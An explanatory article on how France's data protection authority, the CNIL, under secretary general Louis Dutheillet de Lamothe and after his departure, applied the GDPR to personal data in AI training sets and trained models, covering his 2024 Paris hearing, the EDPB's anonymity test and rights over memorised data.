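# Louis Dutheillet de Lamothe on applying the GDPR to AI training data

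## Who Louis Dutheillet de Lamothe is and what the GDPR asks of AI developers

Louis Dutheillet de Lamothe is a senior French official who ran the staff of the CNIL, France's data protection authority, from April 2020 until the first half of 2025. ChatGPT was released during those years, and the CNIL had to work out whether, and on what terms, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows developers to train AI systems on information about real people. The CNIL advises on and enforces the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018. Few of Dutheillet de Lamothe's own statements on the subject are on record, and the main source is the transcript of a hearing before Paris city councillors on 27 September 2024. The CNIL published far more guidance in its own name, some of it while he was there and some after he left.

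### His career and his office

Dutheillet de Lamothe is a member of the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which also hears appeals against the CNIL's decisions. A speaker's biography for a June 2024 conference, *Mr Louis Dutheillet de Lamothe*, describes a classic route into the French senior civil service: the École normale supérieure, Sciences Po in Paris, then the École nationale d'administration, from which he graduated in 2010. At the Conseil d'État he prepared cases as a rapporteur and headed the court's legal research centre. He then became a public rapporteur, the member who gives the judges an independent opinion on how to decide a case, and specialised in town planning and environmental law. He became secretary general of the CNIL on 11 April 2020. He therefore came to AI as an administrative lawyer rather than an engineer, which suited the largely interpretive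 problem of applying a regulation that predates ChatGPT to the models behind it.

He left the post of secretary general sometime between 1 January and 2 June 2025. An organisation chart in the CNIL's *Rapport annuel 2024* (2025) lists him in the post on 1 January, and the CNIL's *Décision du 2 juin 2025 portant délégation de signature de la présidente* (2025) shows that Vincent Villette held it by 2 June. The decision does not give the date of the handover or his predecessor's next post. Villette was still secretary general in June 2026, according to a later delegation by the CNIL (2026).

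The June 2025 decision lists what Villette, as secretary general, may sign in the president's name. He may close an inspection, extend the deadline in a formal notice, and give a written opinion to an organisation that consults the CNIL before it starts a risky use of data. He also recruits and pays the staff, manages the budget, and has authority over the managers. The decision replaced one of June 2022, from his predecessor's time, so it is a good guide to the office but doesn't prove that Dutheillet de Lamothe held each of these powers.

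In 2024 the CNIL had 298 staff and a budget of €28.2 million. It carried out 321 inspections and handled 1,448 requests for advice that year. Its June 2025 organisation chart includes directorates for legal support, investigations and sanctions, complaints, and technology, and the technology directorate has its own AI department.

The CNIL's staff write drafts, but its eighteen commissioners make the decisions. They include six members of the high courts, four parliamentarians and five people chosen for their expertise, and they meet once a week on an agenda that the president sets. According to the CNIL's annual report, a rapporteur presents a draft, the commissioners discuss it, and the president may at any moment call on the secretary general or another official to explain a point. As secretary general, Dutheillet de Lamothe is not a commissioner and has no vote. A separate panel of five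 commissioners and its own chair imposes fines, and it hears the secretary general only if necessary. Marie-Laure Denis, president since February 2019, speaks for the institution. A decree of January 2024 gave her another five years (CNIL, 2024).

This limits what anyone can attribute to him. His staff may have drafted a recommendation on training data that he would have worded differently, and the commissioners may have changed a passage he liked. CNIL texts from before his departure are evidence of the policy he administered but not of his personal opinion, and later texts are evidence of neither.

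The annual report includes a two-page commentary by the secretary general and his deputy, Mathias Moulin, which covers AI among other topics. Only one sentence in it appears under Dutheillet de Lamothe's name alone. In that sentence, he says the CNIL's reorganisation should help it cope with the rapid spread of AI, especially generative AI, and with new laws on data. His remark is about staffing, not about whether a company may train a model on someone's forum posts.

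### Where personal data enter a language model

Building a language model starts with a very large collection of text, including web pages, books, computer code and forum threads. The developer filters it, removes some of the duplicates and cuts the rest into tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model itself is a neural network, a large set of numbers that start with arbitrary values. The network processes a stretch of text and predicts the next token. Software compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right answer more likely. After repeating this over billions or trillions of tokens, the network can plausibly continue almost any text. Developers usually train it further on sample answers and on people's ratings of its replies before they put it into a product.

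Suppose a woman writes on a public forum, under her own name, about recovering from an operation, and a developer's software copies the page. Information about her can now appear at four points.

- **The training set.** The page sits there as ordinary text. Anyone with access to the files can search for her name and find it.
- **The trained model.** It has no copy of the page as a file, only the adjusted numbers. But those numbers can retain parts of the training text closely enough for the model to reproduce them, which is what researchers call memorisation.
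- **Users' inputs.** Her employer might paste a letter from her into a chatbot and ask for a summary. If the chatbot's owner keeps such conversations to train the next version, the letter enters a training set as well.
- **The outputs.** The model may repeat what she wrote, or it may make something up about her. An invented statement about a real person is still information about that person.

These points cover both phases that the CNIL's guidance distinguishes. The development phase includes design, building the dataset and training, while deployment is the use of the finished system. The recommendations that the CNIL summarises in *AI system development* (2026) concern only development, but they also apply to systems that keep learning from their users' data.

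### What the GDPR requires

The rules below come from the GDPR and were in force throughout Dutheillet de Lamothe's time at the CNIL. The CNIL's views on them given here come from its 2026 summary, which it published after he had left.

**Personal data** are any information, public or not, about an identified or identifiable living person. The information need not include a name. A forum user's pseudonym and three years of posts about a village, a job and a divorce may be enough for a neighbour to work out who wrote them. The person the data are about is the **data subject**. Some kinds of data, such as those on health, sex life, religion or political opinions, get stricter protection, and a large scrape of the web is bound to include some.

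The **controller** is the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, and it is responsible for that processing. A company that picks the data for its own model is a controller. A contractor that assembles a dataset to a client's exact instructions is only a processor, with narrower duties. Contracts between AI firms often fall between these two cases, so the CNIL looks at who actually made the decisions. If the client sets a goal and leaves the design of the system to the developer, the developer is the controller.

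Every controller needs a **legal basis** for processing personal data, which must be one of the six grounds in Article 6 of the GDPR. Without one, the processing is unlawful, even if the controller is careful in other respects.

| Legal basis | Example from AI training |
|---|---|
| Consent | Volunteers let a company record their voices for a speech model, and lose nothing if they refuse |
| Contract | A novelist orders a writing assistant tuned to her own style and supplies her letters for the purpose |
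| Legal obligation | A law requires a body, in precise terms, to build a detection tool that cannot work without personal data |
| Task in the public interest | PEReN, a French state body, reuses public data in experiments on tools for regulating online platforms |
| Vital interests | Hardly any: this ground is for emergencies, such as the care of an unconscious patient |
| Legitimate interest | A company trains a chatbot on web pages whose writers it has no practical way of asking |

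Developers can rely on consent when they deal with people directly. Otherwise, private companies mostly rely on legitimate interest, which requires that the interest be lawful, that the processing be necessary for it, and that the effect on people not be disproportionate.

**Purpose limitation** requires a controller to collect data for a stated purpose and not to use them in ways incompatible with it. For example, a shop may have kept customers' complaints in order to answer them and now want to train a chatbot on them. If it never told the customers about this use, it must get their consent, rely on a law that permits the reuse, or pass a compatibility test. The test depends on how close the new purpose is to the old one, the context in which the shop collected the data, how private the data are, the possible effects on the customers, and the shop's safeguards.

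Under **data minimisation**, a controller may use only data that are adequate, relevant and necessary for the purpose. The shop's chatbot has to learn what a complaint about a late parcel looks like, but it doesn't need the customer's phone number to do so. The CNIL asks developers to think beforehand about which personal data are useful and to use technical means to collect only those, though it does not read the principle as a ban on very large datasets. It also asks them to prefer the technique that gets a comparable result with the least personal data, and so not to use deep learning by default. That advice has some relevance for a company that wants to sort invoices, but very little for one building a large language model, which depends on deep learning.

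Data subjects also have rights against the controller. The **right of access** lets the forum user ask a developer whether her posts are in its training set, and get a copy of them along with any available information on where the developer obtained them. Under the **right to rectification**, a man acquitted of fraud can have a dataset corrected if it labels him a convicted fraudster. The **right to erasure** lets someone ask for her photograph to be deleted from an image collection. The **right to object** depends on a person's particular situation. For example, a woman hiding from a violent former partner has a strong case for keeping pages that mention her address out of training. All these rights have conditions, and a controller may refuse a request that is manifestly unfounded or excessive.

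People cannot use these rights if they do not know that a developer has their data, so the GDPR also requires controllers to inform them. For large web collections, the controller may often publish a general notice instead of writing to each person. This is realistic, but most of the people concerned will never read the notice. The CNIL recommends leaving some time between the notice and the start of training, because rights are harder to exercise afterwards.

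Developers must also secure the data, limit how long they keep it and, where the risks are high, carry out a formal impact assessment. The CNIL strongly recommends one when a project meets two criteria from a list that includes large-scale collection, sensitive data and innovative technology. A language model trained on the open web seems to meet all three.

### Five questions about training

Developers often tell the CNIL that they find the GDPR hard to apply, especially when they train models. The CNIL replies that the regulation does not prevent AI innovation in Europe. Both may well be right, since a rule can permit an activity and still be difficult to follow. Five questions make the GDPR difficult to apply to AI training.

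The GDPR requires developers to have a legal basis for using personal data, even when they have never met the people in it. Consent gives individuals the most control, but it is usually impossible to obtain at the scale of the web. Under legitimate interest, the company that wants the data is the first to judge whether it may use it, so much depends on how strictly an authority checks the company's reasoning.

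The GDPR still covers personal data published on public websites, so developers cannot assume they may take it. Someone who posts on a forum expects strangers to read the post, and perhaps a search engine to list it. It is much less clear whether they expect the post to be collected by web scraping, the automated collection of content from websites, and used to train a commercial model.

The GDPR's minimisation principle limits developers to the data their purpose requires, so it only has an effect if that purpose is narrow enough to make some data unnecessary. This is difficult for a general-purpose model, which has no single use. The CNIL still requires a stated purpose, though some object that a fixed one makes no sense for models that may develop abilities nobody planned. It has adapted the rule for AI. It considers "the development and improvement of an AI system" too vague, but accepts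 a purpose that names the type of system and its technically feasible capabilities. This may exclude little data, since nearly any text is relevant to a large language model meant to write, translate and summarise.

People's rights over their data are harder to apply once a model has been trained. A developer can easily delete someone's forum post from a dataset, but doing so does not change the finished model, and no particular group of the model's parameters corresponds to that person. To be certain of removing the person's influence, the developer would have to retrain the model without their text, which is very expensive for a large model.

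That problem arises only if the model itself contains personal data. The GDPR does not apply to an anonymous model, meaning one from which nobody could obtain personal data by means reasonably likely to be used. The developer of such a model is still responsible for its training set, but nobody can demand erasure from the model. If personal data can be extracted, the regulation applies to every copy of the model, including copies downloaded by companies that had no part in collecting the text.

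## 2023 to September 2024: the first CNIL guidance and his account of it in Paris

### The first guidance

The CNIL was advising AI developers before ChatGPT came out. According to its web page *AI* (September 2022), developers must always build, train and deploy a system for a clearly defined purpose, which they must settle at the design stage. This rule suits a tool that looks for tumours in X-rays, but it is much harder to apply to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released two months later and people used for almost anything involving text.

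In January 2023 the CNIL set up an AI department of engineers and lawyers to study privacy risks and prepare for the AI Act, the EU's law on AI systems, according to its *Rapport annuel 2022*. Three of the eighteen posts the CNIL gained in 2023 went to this small department, according to its *Rapport annuel 2023* (2024). The CNIL followed with an action plan on 16 May. That summer it met French companies, laboratories and public bodies, all of which asked for legal certainty. On 11 October it opened a two-month consultation on its first draft how-to sheets, which are non-binding recommendations on developing AI systems.

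Some of the people the CNIL met feared that the GDPR would hinder or even prevent AI research. The CNIL answered their objections one at a time in *Artificial intelligence*, the announcement that came with the drafts. To see what its answers mean in practice, suppose a company in Lyon wants to train a general-purpose French language model and has found an archive of old forum threads that a university once put online.

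- **Purpose limitation.** The company can't know whether its customers will use the model to draft letters or to teach grammar. The drafts already let it name the type of system and its main functions instead, so "a language model that writes, summarises and translates French" would probably be enough.
- **Data minimisation.** The size of the archive is no obstacle in itself, but the company should leave out unnecessary personal data. It has a good reason to keep the threads and no obvious reason to keep the members' email addresses.
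- **Retention.** It may keep the dataset for a long time if it can justify doing so. The CNIL's reasoning is that good datasets take a lot of money and scientific work to build, and that some become standards for a whole research community.
- **Reuse.** It may use the university's archive unless someone collected the data in a manifestly unlawful way, and provided that training is compatible with the original purpose. The word "manifestly" helps the company a good deal. It seems to require a check for obvious problems, such as a stolen database, rather than a full investigation.

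The CNIL answered yes, with conditions, on all four points. Its answer on the question of purpose was noticeably looser than the 2022 wording. The conditions leave a lot to the developer's judgment, since the developer is the first to decide which personal data are "unnecessary".

The consultation drew 43 responses, including 29 from businesses, seven from non-profit organisations and four from individuals, according to the CNIL's *AI* (2024). The people whose posts end up in training sets therefore had little say compared with the companies that want to use those posts. The CNIL then clarified or amended several passages, including those on web scraping and impact assessments. The final series was out in French by 23 April 2024, when Leautier and Artola presented its eight sheets in a webinar for the CNIL (*Intelligence artificielle : les premières recommandations de la CNIL*, 2024). The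 English announcement is dated 7 June.

The series covered the choice of a legal basis in general, but the CNIL postponed the conditions for relying on legitimate interest and the sheets on informing people and handling their rights. A company that wanted to train on the open web could therefore learn how to word its purpose, but not yet whether it had a legal basis.

The sheets also have limited legal force. According to the CNIL's *What is the scope of the AI how-to sheets?* (2024), a controller may depart from them on its own responsibility if it can justify its choices, and some recommendations go further than the GDPR requires.

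### The Paris hearing

Dutheillet de Lamothe explained this policy at the Paris hearing on 27 September 2024, transcribed in the Ville de Paris' *Auditions d'acteurs du secteur de l'intelligence artificielle (IA)* (2024). He spent just over an hour with Pénélope Komitès, the deputy mayor for innovation, Émile Meunier, a Green councillor, and several officials and political aides. Three CNIL colleagues came with him, including Félicien Vallet, the head of the AI department.

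The city was working out how to use AI in its own services, so the discussion was mostly about water meters and welfare offices, and hardly touched on companies that train models on the whole web. He did not discuss web scraping or legitimate interest. The transcript is loosely edited. It misspells his surname and at one point attributes the answer to Komitès's question to Komitès herself. It is a fair guide to his arguments, but its exact wording shouldn't be relied on heavily.

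He may well have said more elsewhere. The conference page *Mr Louis Dutheillet de Lamothe* lists him on two panels in Venice on 12 June 2024. One was about sandboxes, in which regulators help selected organisations test new products under supervision. The programme, *How Can Compliance Sandboxes Help You?* (2024), lists the panel's questions but not his answers, and no record of them has turned up. He also told the Paris councillors that Parliament questioned him constantly. By its own count, the CNIL attended 31 parliamentary hearings in 2023, but the figure does not show how many he attended or how many were about AI.

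### What he said about training data

He told the councillors that developers often train AI on personal data that are more or less sensitive and "more or less public", but that these remain personal data, as the GDPR provides.

He then said that AI systems keep such data in memory, and that a chatbot that seems to leak someone's details is reproducing data from its training. His example was a system trained on water records that include residents' names. When someone later asks it about a particular Madame So-and-so, it gives her water consumption, address and meter code. The example may come from the CNIL's work, since he later mentioned that the Nantes metropolitan authority had joined a CNIL sandbox with a project on water consumption.

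He gave a second case, from press reports, in which ChatGPT had reproduced a company's computer code for users on the other side of the world. He also pointed out that a system can output personal data without having memorised it. For example, if someone gave a chatbot the transcript of that meeting and asked for a summary, the summary would contain personal data.

His account of memorisation correctly describes what can happen, but he didn't say how often it happens or how much a developer can do to prevent it. A model trained on a few thousand meter records may behave very differently from one trained on trillions of words in which a forum post appeared once. He also didn't address when a model itself counts as containing personal data, a legal question on which European authorities took a common position that December.

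Later in the hearing he argued that the risks of AI are directly proportional to how much personal data it uses and how sensitive the data are, contrasting shoe sizes with health, religion and opinions. He saw no risk to individuals in even a very large AI system that predicts where rain will fall or when the Seine will flood.

This is a sensible rule for privacy. It goes too far as a statement about AI in general, because a badly wrong flood forecast can get people killed without using any personal data. Komitès had asked him about a National Assembly report that proposed giving the CNIL a larger role in regulating AI. Dutheillet de Lamothe supported the proposal, which helps explain the statement, because if the risks of AI follow personal data, then the data protection authority is the natural body to supervise AI. He added that the choice belonged to the government and Parliament.

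### Keeping trained models in-house

Meunier asked whether cities should buy AI systems jointly. Dutheillet de Lamothe supported this because it saves money, but he warned that pooling resources gives more people access to the data and so increases the risks. For the most sensitive services, such as municipal police and social services, he said the CNIL encourages organisations to keep the models they have trained on computers they own and run, rather than in a cloud that another company controls. The advice fits his point about memory, since a model that can reproduce a welfare file needs as much protection as the file itself.

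He was open about the cost, describing ministries that wanted to use AI to spot problems in large amounts of sensitive data. A ministry might get a quote of €250,000 to start training on its own locked-down machines, compared with €32,000 in the cloud. The CNIL therefore encouraged four ministries to share a set of machines and train the system further for their own needs, at about €50,000 each.

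These are round numbers from an anecdote, and four payments of €50,000 total €200,000, not €250,000. They still show that sharing removes most of the extra cost, though each ministry pays over 50% more than it would in the cloud. Sharing also brings back some of the risk he had just described, since the ministries' data would be on the same servers. He didn't explain how they would keep their data apart. A small town with no partners would presumably pay closer to the full price.

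### The bargain with developers

Much of his opening statement was about legal certainty. Everyone tells the CNIL the same things, he said. They don't understand the rules, they don't know whether what they are doing is legal, and they worry that one day someone will call it illegal and their bank will cut off their funding. He presented the how-to sheets as the answer, in what he called a kind of give-and-take with the industry. It works like this:

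1. The CNIL publishes instructions as quickly as it can, without waiting for the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the EU's national authorities agree on common positions.
2. Developers put the protections in those instructions into practice.
3. The CNIL treats the developers who do so as compliant.
4. If European doctrine or a court ruling later contradicts the instructions, the CNIL tells developers what has changed and gives them time to adapt.

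He expected to need the fourth step. He said the EDPB would disagree with something on page 65 of the CNIL's guide, and a court would disagree with something on page 14. His staff were taking a risk by publishing first, but in the meantime companies would have something to show their lawyers and lenders. In the transcript, he describes the first sheets of the guide as still in consultation, whereas Vallet correctly told the same meeting that the CNIL had already adopted them. He seems to have been out of date, or the transcript is wrong.

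A city official, Ottavia Danino, then asked whether the CNIL would issue *rescrits*, formal rulings like those the French tax administration gives. A taxpayer can hold the administration to such a ruling even if it turns out to be wrong. Dutheillet de Lamothe said the CNIL had no right to do this, because no law provides for it. He offered good faith instead, saying that the CNIL answers about 1,500 requests from companies a year and that it was out of the question to fine a company at a later inspection for following advice that proved unlawful. The figure is about right, since the CNIL received 1,651 requests for advice in 2023, though some may not have come from companies.

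This is a valuable promise, but it is weaker than a *rescrit*. He had no vote on fines, and he admitted that the courts could overturn what the CNIL did. A person whose data a developer has used can also sue the developer directly under the GDPR, whatever the CNIL thinks. The promise only covers developers who follow the instructions, and somebody has to check that they do. He called auditing AI systems probably the hardest part of the action plan, and Vallet said the CNIL, whose AI department had five people, was only starting on it.

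The CNIL gives a few organisations closer help through two programmes. One is a sandbox for public bodies or companies in a chosen field. In the other, which lasts six months, CNIL staff meet a company or local authority every two to four weeks and work through its problems one by one. Dutheillet de Lamothe said that both were very popular and took up a great deal of staff time, which is why the CNIL takes only a handful of projects in each round and publishes the lessons for everyone else.

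Dutheillet de Lamothe did not accept that Europe had to choose between innovation and protection. He said no wave of technology would make the CNIL give up on fundamental rights, but he also didn't want people to say in twenty years that the United States had the technology giants while Europe had the GDPR. He wanted Europe to have a level of protection unique in the world and still be competitive.

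A few months earlier, in a commentary in the CNIL's report on 2023, he and his deputy Mathias Moulin had written that the interests the CNIL must take into account were increasingly in tension. They listed not slowing innovation alongside keeping it respectful of individual freedoms. That description is more realistic than the one he gave the councillors, because the CNIL does sometimes have to choose. He gave them an example himself when he said that the CNIL considers some uses of cameras that analyse people's behaviour in the street impossible until a law authorises them.

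### Barczentewicz's objection

The legal scholar Mikołaj Barczentewicz raised two problems with this approach after the CNIL published more AI guidance in February 2025. In *The New French Way of AI Policy*, Barczentewicz (2025) called the new guidance a serious attempt to enable AI and, with one narrower exception, the best he had seen in the EU. But he objected that it shows only how the French authority will act. A business that operates in several EU countries may find that stricter authorities outvote the CNIL in the EDPB, as they had already outvoted Ireland's authority. He also argued that even under the French guidance, the cost of compliance gives bigger companies a significant advantage.

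Dutheillet de Lamothe had conceded much of the first point five months earlier, when he said that European doctrine would end up differing from the CNIL's. He said companies would then get a warning and time to adapt. This may be enough for a start-up with its base and users in France, since the CNIL is the authority most likely to inspect it. It helps a company based elsewhere in the EU less, because the authority in the country of a company's main establishment normally leads on cross-border cases. In July 2024, for example, the Dutch authority fined Uber €290 million, in cooperation with the CNIL. He could not promise that the Dutch would give anyone time to adapt, and the CNIL itself could not keep to a grace period if the EDPB adopted a binding decision against it.

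In their joint commentary on 2023, Dutheillet de Lamothe and Moulin complained that differences between national procedures were hindering the GDPR, and in the one on 2024 they backed a European regulation to harmonise those procedures. Harmonisation would help national authorities handle shared cases faster and with fewer disputes about who does what, but a majority of them could still disagree with the CNIL about what the GDPR allows a developer to do with a forum archive.

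His remarks are a better answer on costs. Free instructions are most valuable to a company that can't afford a large legal department, and it is small companies that worry about the bank. The joint commentary on 2024 also acknowledges that small firms find the GDPR complex, and calls on the EDPB and the CNIL to publish short, simple documents for them. The guide is not yet such a document, since it was long enough for him to joke about page 65. A start-up still has to read it, document its choices and perhaps carry out an impact assessment, while a large company can spread the cost of that work over far more revenue. The most generous help, six months of regular meetings with CNIL staff, goes to only a few organisations at a time.

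## December 2024 to July 2025: personal data inside trained models and people's rights over them

Dutheillet de Lamothe said at the Paris hearing that AI systems keep personal data in memory. This raises the legal question of whether a trained model itself counts as personal data. If it does, people have rights over the model as well as over the training set and the chatbot's answers.

### The Hamburg view

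Two months before the hearing, Hamburg's data protection authority, the HmbBfDI, had taken the opposite view, arguing in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that language models store no personal data. Bloomberg Law's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024) called the finding controversial.

Much of the argument is about tokens. A name like "Mia Müller" becomes fragments such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The model stores only numbers that make "ller" a likely continuation of "Mü" in some contexts, not the name itself. The HmbBfDI compared these fragments with things the EU's Court of Justice has treated as personal data, such as IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers. Each of those points to a particular person or to something they own, which a fragment like "ller" does not do.

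The HmbBfDI knew that researchers had got models to reproduce training data. It replied that a model's output can match training data by coincidence, and that checking this requires the original training data, which developers rarely publish in full. Under the court's case law, data are personal only if someone can identify the person by lawful means and without disproportionate effort. The HmbBfDI thought that attacks on models might be unlawful and require disproportionate effort.

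On this view, people can demand that what a chatbot says about them be corrected or erased, but they have no rights over the model. A company may also use a model that someone else trained unlawfully. The Danish authority had taken a similar position in October 2023, when it compared a model to a statistical report.

A model can contain personal data even if none of the fragments it stores identifies anyone on its own. A single letter doesn't identify anyone either, yet medical records are made of letters. The relevant question is whether someone can get the information back out. The HmbBfDI is right that no key restores the whole training set, but that does little to help a person whose own address does come out.

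The argument from effort is stronger, but it depends on how hard it is to extract the data. In *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten*, a submission to Germany's federal data protection authority, Pesch (2025) wrote that researchers had extracted training data, including personal data, from every relevant pre-trained language model. Pesch, a law professor in Erlangen, added that chatbot users can already do this by asking simple questions beginning "Who is". Citing two independent sources, Pesch also reported that the HmbBfDI expressly gave up its view at a court hearing in Cologne on Meta's AI training.

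### How much models retain

Nobody knows how much personal data could be extracted from existing models. Pesch noted that researchers can't yet extract training data efficiently and systematically, though their methods keep improving.

According to Nolte, Finck and Meding's *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025), memorisation increases with the capacity of the model, how often an example appears in the training data, and the length of the prompt. A politician's date of birth, which appears on thousands of pages, is therefore much more likely to be memorised than a forum post that appeared once. But unusual records are also at risk, especially in a small dataset like the water records that Dutheillet de Lamothe described.

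Companies tend to see the risk as smaller. The CNIL received 27 replies to a questionnaire on the subject, 17 of them from private companies, and summarised them in a *Synthèse des contributions* (June 2025). Some respondents said that attacks were expensive and that only certain specialised researchers could carry them out. The replies are weak evidence of how hard such attacks are, because 16 of the 27 people who filled in the questionnaire had mainly legal jobs and none had a technical job in information security.

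### The EDPB's test

The Irish data protection authority asked the EDPB in September 2024 whether AI models trained on personal data are anonymous, because national authorities had no common position. The board replied on 17 December, while Dutheillet de Lamothe was still secretary general of the CNIL. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), it rejected the idea that such models are always anonymous and told authorities to examine each one separately.

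A model tuned on recordings of a man's voice to imitate him, for example, fails immediately because it plainly contains information about him. For models without such a purpose, the authority works through four questions.

1. **Who might try to obtain the data?** The authority considers the developer, other users, and people who were never supposed to have access. A model that anyone can download may need to withstand much more than one that only a company's employees can reach.
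2. **What means could they use?** Any means that someone is reasonably likely to use will count. This depends on the cost and time involved, on current and developing technology, and on what other information the person could combine with the model's output.
3. **How likely are they to succeed?** Someone might extract data directly from the model, or get them in reply to a query, perhaps by accident. Both likelihoods must be insignificant for every person in the training data.
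4. **What can the developer show?** The authority looks at how the developer chose and cleaned its sources, whether it used training methods that protect privacy, and which attacks it tested. A successful test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks it covered.

The third question is the hardest for a large language model, because the model fails the test if even one person's data come out easily. The EDPB gave no figure for "insignificant". The fourth question puts the burden on the developer. If the developer's records don't convince the authority, the authority may find that the developer has broken the GDPR's accountability rule, without extracting anything itself.

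The EDPB did agree with Hamburg that if a model really is anonymous, unlawful training should not affect the lawfulness of using it later. But a company that adopts a model containing personal data must make an appropriate check that the developer didn't train it unlawfully. It should look at, for example, where the data came from and whether a court or authority has found an infringement.

### What developers must tell people

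The CNIL published two how-to sheets on 7 February 2025, one on informing people and one on their rights. Dutheillet de Lamothe may still have been secretary general, but the announcement, *AI and GDPR* (2025), doesn't mention him. English versions followed in January 2026 with at least one later addition. Their main points match the National Law Review's February 2025 summary of the French originals, *CNIL Publishes Recommendations on AI and GDP* (2025).

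Under the CNIL's *Informing data subjects* (2026), a developer that relies on a general notice should normally name its sources precisely if it used only a few. If it used many websites, it may list categories, such as press sites or discussion forums on health, and perhaps name a few of the main sites. If the model has memorised personal data, people should also be told that.

The draft had asked for more, including the domain names and web addresses of scraped pages. According to the CNIL's *Synthèse des contributions* (February 2025), which covers 62 contributions, many respondents objected that the GDPR doesn't explicitly require this disclosure, that it would expose trade secrets, and that it could make attacks on the model easier. Others replied that people generally don't know that developers use their data. The CNIL partly accepted the objections and now treats publishing web addresses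 only as good practice.

The CNIL also refused some respondents' request to presume that contacting people individually is always disproportionate for large language models. It said that the volume of data doesn't prove this by itself. It accepts a general notice for low-risk data from many websites if people are bound to know that the data are public, as with open encyclopaedias. A company that still has its customers' email addresses should write to them.

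The CNIL says this information is meant to let people work out whether a developer has their data. A list of categories does that badly. The woman who wrote about her operation would learn that the developer had used health forums, but she would have to ask whether hers was among them.

### Rights over the training set

A developer may not be able to find the data of a person who makes a request. Under the CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026), it doesn't have to keep names or other identifiers just to answer requests. If it blurred faces in photographs to protect people, it doesn't have to keep the originals. But the person may supply a username or the address of a web page containing the data, and if the developer can then find the data, it must deal with the request.

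A person who uses the right of access gets a copy of their data, including any labels that annotators attached to it. If they have a valid claim to erasure or objection, the developer deletes the data and its labels and tells everyone who received the dataset, unless telling them is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The CNIL suggests, but doesn't require, indexing scraped pages by web address to make these requests easier to handle. This gives developers an awkward incentive to keep poor indexes, because they will then be able to grant fewer requests.

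The CNIL also encourages lists of people who don't want developers to collect their data. Two academics objected that such lists make individuals do the work of preventing scraping. The CNIL kept the suggestion, which applies only where a list suits the processing.

### Retraining, filters and refusals

The CNIL considers that large language models trained on public sources generally contain personal data, especially about public figures. It accepts that a developer usually can't find everything a model has memorised about one person. The developer of a generative model should therefore have a procedure for querying the model using details the person provides. If the model outputs personal data, the developer should give the person examples. If it doesn't, the developer should say that the model may still have memorised some.

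When people ask to have their data corrected or erased, or object to its use, the CNIL prefers that the developer retrain the model on a corrected dataset, if it still has the data. The developer may handle several requests together in the next version. The GDPR gives it one month to respond, and up to two more if the requests are complex or numerous. If retraining is disproportionate, or while people wait for the next version, the CNIL accepts a filter on the system's outputs, which leaves the data in the model. The developer must show that the filter works and that users can't bypass it.

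A developer may refuse a request when the cost or difficulty of meeting it is out of proportion to the harm. The CNIL gives the example of a public figure who wants to be removed from a language model that correctly describes their public role. Retraining would be very expensive, so the developer may in principle refuse. In another example, a model for insurers reveals how much a man received for his claim. The developer must in principle offer a solution, even though he never objected to his data being in the training set.

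This compromise came out of a sharp disagreement in the CNIL's consultation. Some respondents said that retraining is always disproportionate, at least for general-purpose models. Others could accept it at intervals, perhaps every six months, and one company pointed out that developers update most commercial models regularly anyway. One respondent argued that the GDPR contains no exception for costly retraining. The CNIL sided mostly with those who could accept periodic retraining, and said that a developer may avoid retraining if it would disproportionately harm other fundamental rights, including the developer's freedom to run a business.

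The objection about the missing exception still has some force. The CNIL reasons that erasure mostly follows from the right to object, which a controller may override if it has compelling grounds. This reasoning works for a public figure whose data the developer used lawfully, but it is less convincing when someone asks the developer to erase health data it had no right to use, because the GDPR doesn't list cost as a reason to keep unlawfully processed data.

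Most respondents supported filters, though one trade association doubted they work well enough and two others worried about bias and performance. Pesch, who thinks language models are personal data, also accepts filters in some cases, partly because removing some people's data from a model can make other people's data easier to extract.

### Deciding whether a model is anonymous

On 22 July 2025, after Dutheillet de Lamothe had left, the CNIL turned the EDPB's test into a procedure for developers. Under the English version, *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), a developer that has trained a model on personal data first looks for signs of memorisation, such as names or addresses in the dataset, duplicates, rare records, and a large number of parameters relative to the amount of data. In most cases the developer must then test the model with attacks, starting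 with the easiest.

A model can reveal whose data it was trained on without repeating any text. In one of the CNIL's examples, a neural network learns to recognise household appliances from electricity use. If only a few homes in the dataset have a certain appliance, the network may give noticeably higher confidence scores for those homes than for others. Someone could use that difference to work out which households were in the dataset.

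In another example, a hospital takes a language model trained on public text and trains it further on pseudonymised medical reports. Simple questions get the model to reveal personal data from the public text. The hospital can stop testing there if it assumes that the medical reports are just as easy to extract and protects the model accordingly, or it can continue with harder attacks to find out how exposed the reports are.

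Under the guidance, companies can also keep the use of a non-anonymous model outside the GDPR. They can put the model inside a system that prevents users from reaching it directly, restrict access and filter the outputs. Attack tests must then show that the likelihood of extracting personal data through the system is insignificant. A chatbot on the developer's own servers might pass, but anyone who shares the model itself still has to comply with the GDPR.

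If personal data later come out of a supposedly anonymous model, the developer must consider whether a data breach has occurred. The developer may escape liability if it did a sufficient, documented analysis, could not have foreseen the new attack that exposed the data, and reacted properly. This is close to the bargain Dutheillet de Lamothe had described in Paris.

Few small companies can run these tests themselves. According to the CNIL's *PANAME* announcement, even open-source testing methods need a lot of work before a company can use them in production, and no common framework exists. The CNIL therefore launched PANAME (Privacy Auditing of AI Models) in June 2025 with PEReN, the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI and a publicly funded research project on privacy. The partners planned to build a software library for testing models within 18 months and make it at least partly open source.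 In March 2026 they were looking for organisations to try it, according to the CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt (AMI)* (2026).

### A home address in a chatbot's answer

Suppose a woman has moved to escape a violent former partner, and a chatbot gives her new address to anyone who asks. She asks the company that developed both the chatbot and its model to remove the address. Her request includes the question she typed, the chatbot's answer, and a link to a sports club's web page that lists her. The company may ask for proof of identity only if it has reasonable doubts about who she is.

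The company first has to find out where the address comes from. If the chatbot looked it up on the web, the model might not contain it. The company should then block the address in the search results it feeds to the model, and she should also ask the club to take down the page. To check whether the model contains the address, the company repeats her question with web search turned off. If the address still appears, the model has probably memorised it, though it could be a guess.

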